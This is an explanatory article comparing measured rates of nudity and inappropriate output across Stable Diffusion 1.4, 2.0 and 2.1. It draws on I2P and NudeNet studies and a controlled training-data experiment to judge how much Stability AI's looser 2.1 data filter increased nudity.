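Most of the tests used I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 prompts that users had written for the first Stable Diffusion. The prompts came from Lexica, a website that collects generated pictures along with their prompts. I2P includes the prompts behind up to 250 of the top results for each of 26 search terms, such as "nudity", "vandalism" and "self-harm". Many of the prompts do not mention nudity or violence, so the tests also detect inappropriate pictures that the prompts did not explicitly request.

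The developers generated ten pictures per prompt and checked them with two classifiers. Q16 detects many kinds of inappropriate content, while NudeNet detects exposed body parts, though the developers counted only genitalia. A picture counted as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. On the sexual prompts, 35% of the pictures from version 1.4 were inappropriate, compared with 29% from version 2.0. Across all the prompts, the share rose slightly, from 39% to 40%.

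The overall result is unsurprising, because Stability AI had filtered for sexual content and most of I2P's categories cover other content, such as violence and hate. Q16 also flags many harmless images. The developers' estimate implies that about one image in ten was a false positive.

The difference was much larger for prompts that combined a country or nationality with the word "body". Nude pictures made up 36% of the results from version 1.4 and 12% of those from 2.0. The training data was a likely cause. In LAION's English-language collection, more than 90% of the images that best matched the caption for Japan were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries.

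In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) measured nudity more directly. They generated one image for each I2P prompt and used only NudeNet to detect nine kinds of exposed body part. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the strictly filtered version 2.0 still produced 417, 48% fewer.

### Did nudity return in 2.1?

*Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) compared 2.0 and 2.1 directly. The team, which included three of I2P's four developers, used the same prompts and the same pair of classifiers on 11 models. The table gives the share of inappropriate pictures for four of those models.

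| Model | Sexual prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 38% |
| 2.0-base | 23% | 36% |
| 2.1-base | 22% | 35% |
| A Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned for sexualised pictures | 44% | 51% |

The one-point improvement is too small to mean much, and Brack and colleagues call it slight. Taken at face value, it would mean that loosening the filter did no harm. These figures are comparable only within a single study, since version 1.4 scored 29% here but 35% on the same sexual prompts in the earlier test.

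The measure was also poorly suited to detecting partial nudity, which the looser filter was most likely to bring back. NudeNet was set to detect only genitalia, so a topless picture counted only if Q16 flagged it, and Q16 is weak on nudity because its training images contained very little. Still, the model fine-tuned for sexualised pictures scored twice as high as 2.1, so the test could detect a big change. Stability AI's retraining did not have nearly so large an effect, but a moderate rise in partial nudity could have gone unnoticed.

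Gandikota and colleagues used a broader definition of nudity, which was better suited to detecting such a rise. They tested 2.1 but charted the result without giving a total, and noted only that this version "filters less aggressively".

### Counting body parts

*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) and *RealEra* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) also report their own NudeNet counts for pictures that versions 1.4 and 2.1 generated from I2P prompts. Neither table of counts includes 2.0.

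| Exposed body part | Heng and Soh, 1.4 | Heng and Soh, 2.1 | Liu and colleagues, 1.4 | Liu and colleagues, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 295 | 154 | 266 | 177 |
| Genitalia | 29 | 20 | 25 | 11 |
| Buttocks | 40 | 24 | 29 | 17 |
| Male breasts | 21 | 12 | 42 | 57 |
| Armpits, bellies and feet | 424 | 345 | 381 | 324 |
| Total | 809 | 555 | 743 | 586 |

The total number of images with exposed body parts was 31% lower for 2.1 than for version 1.4 in one study and 21% lower in the other. Gandikota and colleagues found a larger drop, 48%, for 2.0. If their total of 796 for version 1.4 had fallen by only 21% to 31%, 2.1 would have produced roughly 550 to 630 such images, a third to a half more than 2.0. This comparison is the best evidence that nudity increased when Stability AI relaxed the filter.

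This estimate is rough, because three teams got totals of 743, 796 and 809 for the same model and the same prompts. Gandikota and colleagues describe their total as a number of images, whereas the other teams counted body parts, so one picture could add several to the total. The random starting noise, the generation settings and the detector's threshold can also change the result. No simple correction would make the studies agree, since Heng and Soh got the higher count for version 1.4 but the lower one for 2.1.

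Liu and colleagues also copied one row of their table from Heng and Soh's paper. The row gives a total of 292 for Heng and Soh's method. Heng and Soh had compared that total with a starting point of 809, but the later table lists a starting point of 743.

More than half of the detections were armpits, bellies and feet, which could easily appear in a picture of a swimmer. Without these, the number of detections fell by 45% from version 1.4 to 2.1 in Heng and Soh's test and by 28% in the test by Liu and colleagues. NudeNet also makes mistakes about the other body parts. Heng and Soh checked 16 pictures from their own modified model that the detector had flagged for female genitalia, and only 10 showed them. The detector also often labelled men's chests as women's.

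In a second test, Heng and Soh generated 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a naked person". NudeNet detected 1,389 exposed female breasts in the pictures from version 1.4 and 685 in those from 2.1, and 453 and 201 instances of exposed female genitalia. Version 2.1 was therefore less explicit than version 1.4, but it readily produced nudes on request. Stability AI had said that the new filter "still stripped out adult content", which might have led readers to expect a model much less able to produce it.

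### The encoder and the extra training

The filter alone cannot explain the improvement over version 1, because the text encoder and the selection of training images had also changed.

Results for a model called MultiFusion suggest how much the text encoder could matter. MultiFusion uses the image network of version 1.4 with a more powerful text encoder. In tests by Brack and colleagues, 22% of its pictures for the sexual prompts were inappropriate, the same share as for 2.1. The change of encoder, without any stricter filtering of the image network's training data, therefore coincided with as large a fall as the whole step from version 1.4 to 2.1.

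Heng and Soh noticed that the I2P prompts that still produced nudes after their treatment generally named artistic styles or figures associated with nudity rather than asking for it directly. Since version 2 responded less to artists' names, some of these prompts would probably have produced fewer nudes even if Stability AI had not filtered anything.

Comparing 2.0 with 2.1 avoids this problem because both use the same encoder. But 2.1 also had more training, which can change a model's output regardless of what the filter lets through.

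### A controlled experiment

In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues separated these causes by training the same image generator several times on about eight million pictures, changing only the share of unsafe ones. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including violence, weapons, sexual content and nudity. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 90% of them chosen to provoke unsafe pictures.

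With no unsafe training images, 16.6% of the generated images were unsafe. The figure rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, to 25.5% at 5%, and to 26.4% at 9.6%. The first small additions of unsafe images made the most difference. Sexual content and nudity were the categories most sensitive to the training data. The classifier labeled 2.7% of generated images as nudity when the training data was clean, and 4.5% when 1.2% of it was unsafe.

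This makes it more plausible that a looser filter would increase nudity, even if it readmitted only a small share of sexual images, but it does not give a figure for 2.1. Friedrich and colleagues found that the proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the dataset held eight million images and 26.2% when it held one million. That proportion is unknown for Stability AI's data.

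The experiment also confirmed that the encoder and the extra training matter. When the researchers used a text encoder designed to suppress unsafe concepts, unsafe output from the model trained on clean data fell from 16.6% to 9.6%, a larger drop than removing the unsafe images had produced. Fine-tuning on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of them unsafe, raised unsafe output in every model by 4 to 10 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the models became better at drawing realistic pictures of every kind. The same could have happened to 2.1, so even a reliable increase in unsafe output over 2.0 would not prove that the filter caused all of it.

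For harmless prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe, regardless of how much unsafe material the training data contained. If this holds for Stable Diffusion, the looser filter made little difference for harmless prompts, such as a request for a mountain lake. It mattered for people who wanted sexual pictures or whose prompts were sexually suggestive.

Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality in the experiment, which seems to contradict the experience with 2.0. The results probably differ because Friedrich and colleagues removed only the 1.2% of images that a recent classifier had marked as unsafe, while Stability AI's cut-off of 0.1 had discarded many harmless pictures of people. However, the experiment's training images came from other image generators rather than from the web, and its general quality scores might miss a decline in portraits.

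### Mistaking 2.1 for the strictly filtered model

Some researchers have cited 2.1 as a model trained on filtered data but didn't mention that Stability AI had loosened the filter. In *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote that 2.1 was trained on a dataset "with explicit content filtered out" and still generated inappropriate images. They took this as proof that filtering the training data is not enough.

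Their description is partly right, since Stability AI filtered the data throughout, but only leniently in the last stage. The nudity in 2.1's output shows that a model can still produce such pictures after training on strictly filtered data and then on leniently filtered data. Version 2.0 is a better test of how well a strict filter works by itself, because 2.1's results reflect both filters.

Heng and Soh likewise described the training data of 2.1 as "filtered for nudity". Liu and colleagues explained that Stability AI had filtered the data for 2.0, but their results include only 2.1. A reader who takes 2.1 to represent filtering would conclude that it reduces nudity by 21% or 31%, whereas Gandikota and colleagues had measured a 48% reduction for 2.0. Using 2.1 also makes any rival method in the same table look better. The mistake is easy to make because part of the 2.1 model card still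 gave the old cut-off.

Better evidence nevertheless supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that filtering the training data reduces unsafe images but doesn't eliminate them. Version 2.0 still produced hundreds of pictures with exposed body parts, and the model that Friedrich and colleagues trained without any unsafe images still produced unsafe ones.

Brack and colleagues mentioned that the filter for 2.1 was more lenient. Because filtering made so little difference in their tests, they argued for letting a model learn from unsafe images and then instructing it to avoid them. They somewhat understated the value of filtering, since their measure ignored most nudity and the change of encoder affected the comparison with version 1.

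### How people received 2.1

Weights & Biases reported on the day of the release that 2.1 could generate people better than 2.0, but warned that, compared with earlier versions, "the more frisky end of human generation might still be limited". Heng and Soh's later counts for naked people fit that warning well. The article is weaker evidence about anatomy because its example pictures showed corgi puppies.

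The nudity tests do not show whether bodies and hands improved. Liu and colleagues also measured how closely pictures matched ordinary captions, and 2.1 scored 31.5 against 31.3 for version 1.4, which suggests that the two followed descriptions about equally well. This score does not show whether anatomy improved either, because a picture can match its caption and still include a hand with six fingers.

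The puppies illustrated negative prompts, a new DreamStudio feature that turned out to be relevant to nudity. A negative prompt lists things to keep out of the picture. Normally the model makes two predictions at each step, one based on the user's prompt and one based on an empty prompt, and moves the picture towards the first and away from the second. A negative prompt replaces the empty one, so the picture moves away from whatever it lists.

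According to Weights & Biases, negative prompts had worked well with 2.0, but DreamStudio had not supported them at that model's launch. Brack and colleagues later tested a negative prompt that listed nudity, violence and similar things. When 2.1 was given sexual prompts, adding the negative prompt cut the share of inappropriate pictures from 22% to 5%, a far larger effect than either filter had. This helps people who want to avoid such pictures, but anyone who wants them can leave the negative prompt out.

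Some developers kept building on version 1 after 2.1 was available. The popular fine-tuned models that Brack and colleagues tested in 2023 included Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, which was based on version 1.5, and Epic Diffusion, a blend of several version 1 models. Researchers also stayed with version 1. Chen and colleagues still used 1.4 in 2025, citing its widespread use and its "strong generation capabilities". Heng and Soh used 1.4 because the methods they were comparing with their own used it. Version 1 therefore remained in use for years, but these examples don't show how many ordinary users tried 2.1 and went back.

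### Later policy and withdrawal

Friedrich and colleagues write that most major providers now filter sexual images out of training data but leave other harmful material comparatively unfiltered. They think this may help explain why the frequency of nudity in generated images has stayed fairly stable from early Stable Diffusion models to the image generators of 2026, while pictures of self-harm have become much more frequent.

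In July 2025, Stability AI banned sexually explicit output, which the misuse list for 2.1 had not completely ruled out.

In late 2025 the 2.x models disappeared from Stability AI's pages on Hugging Face. People who already had the weights could keep using them, but the published tests are now harder to check. Brack and colleagues, for example, identified the versions they tested by linking to those pages. Anyone repeating their comparison of 2.0 and 2.1 now has to get both models from someone else and confirm that the copies match the originals.
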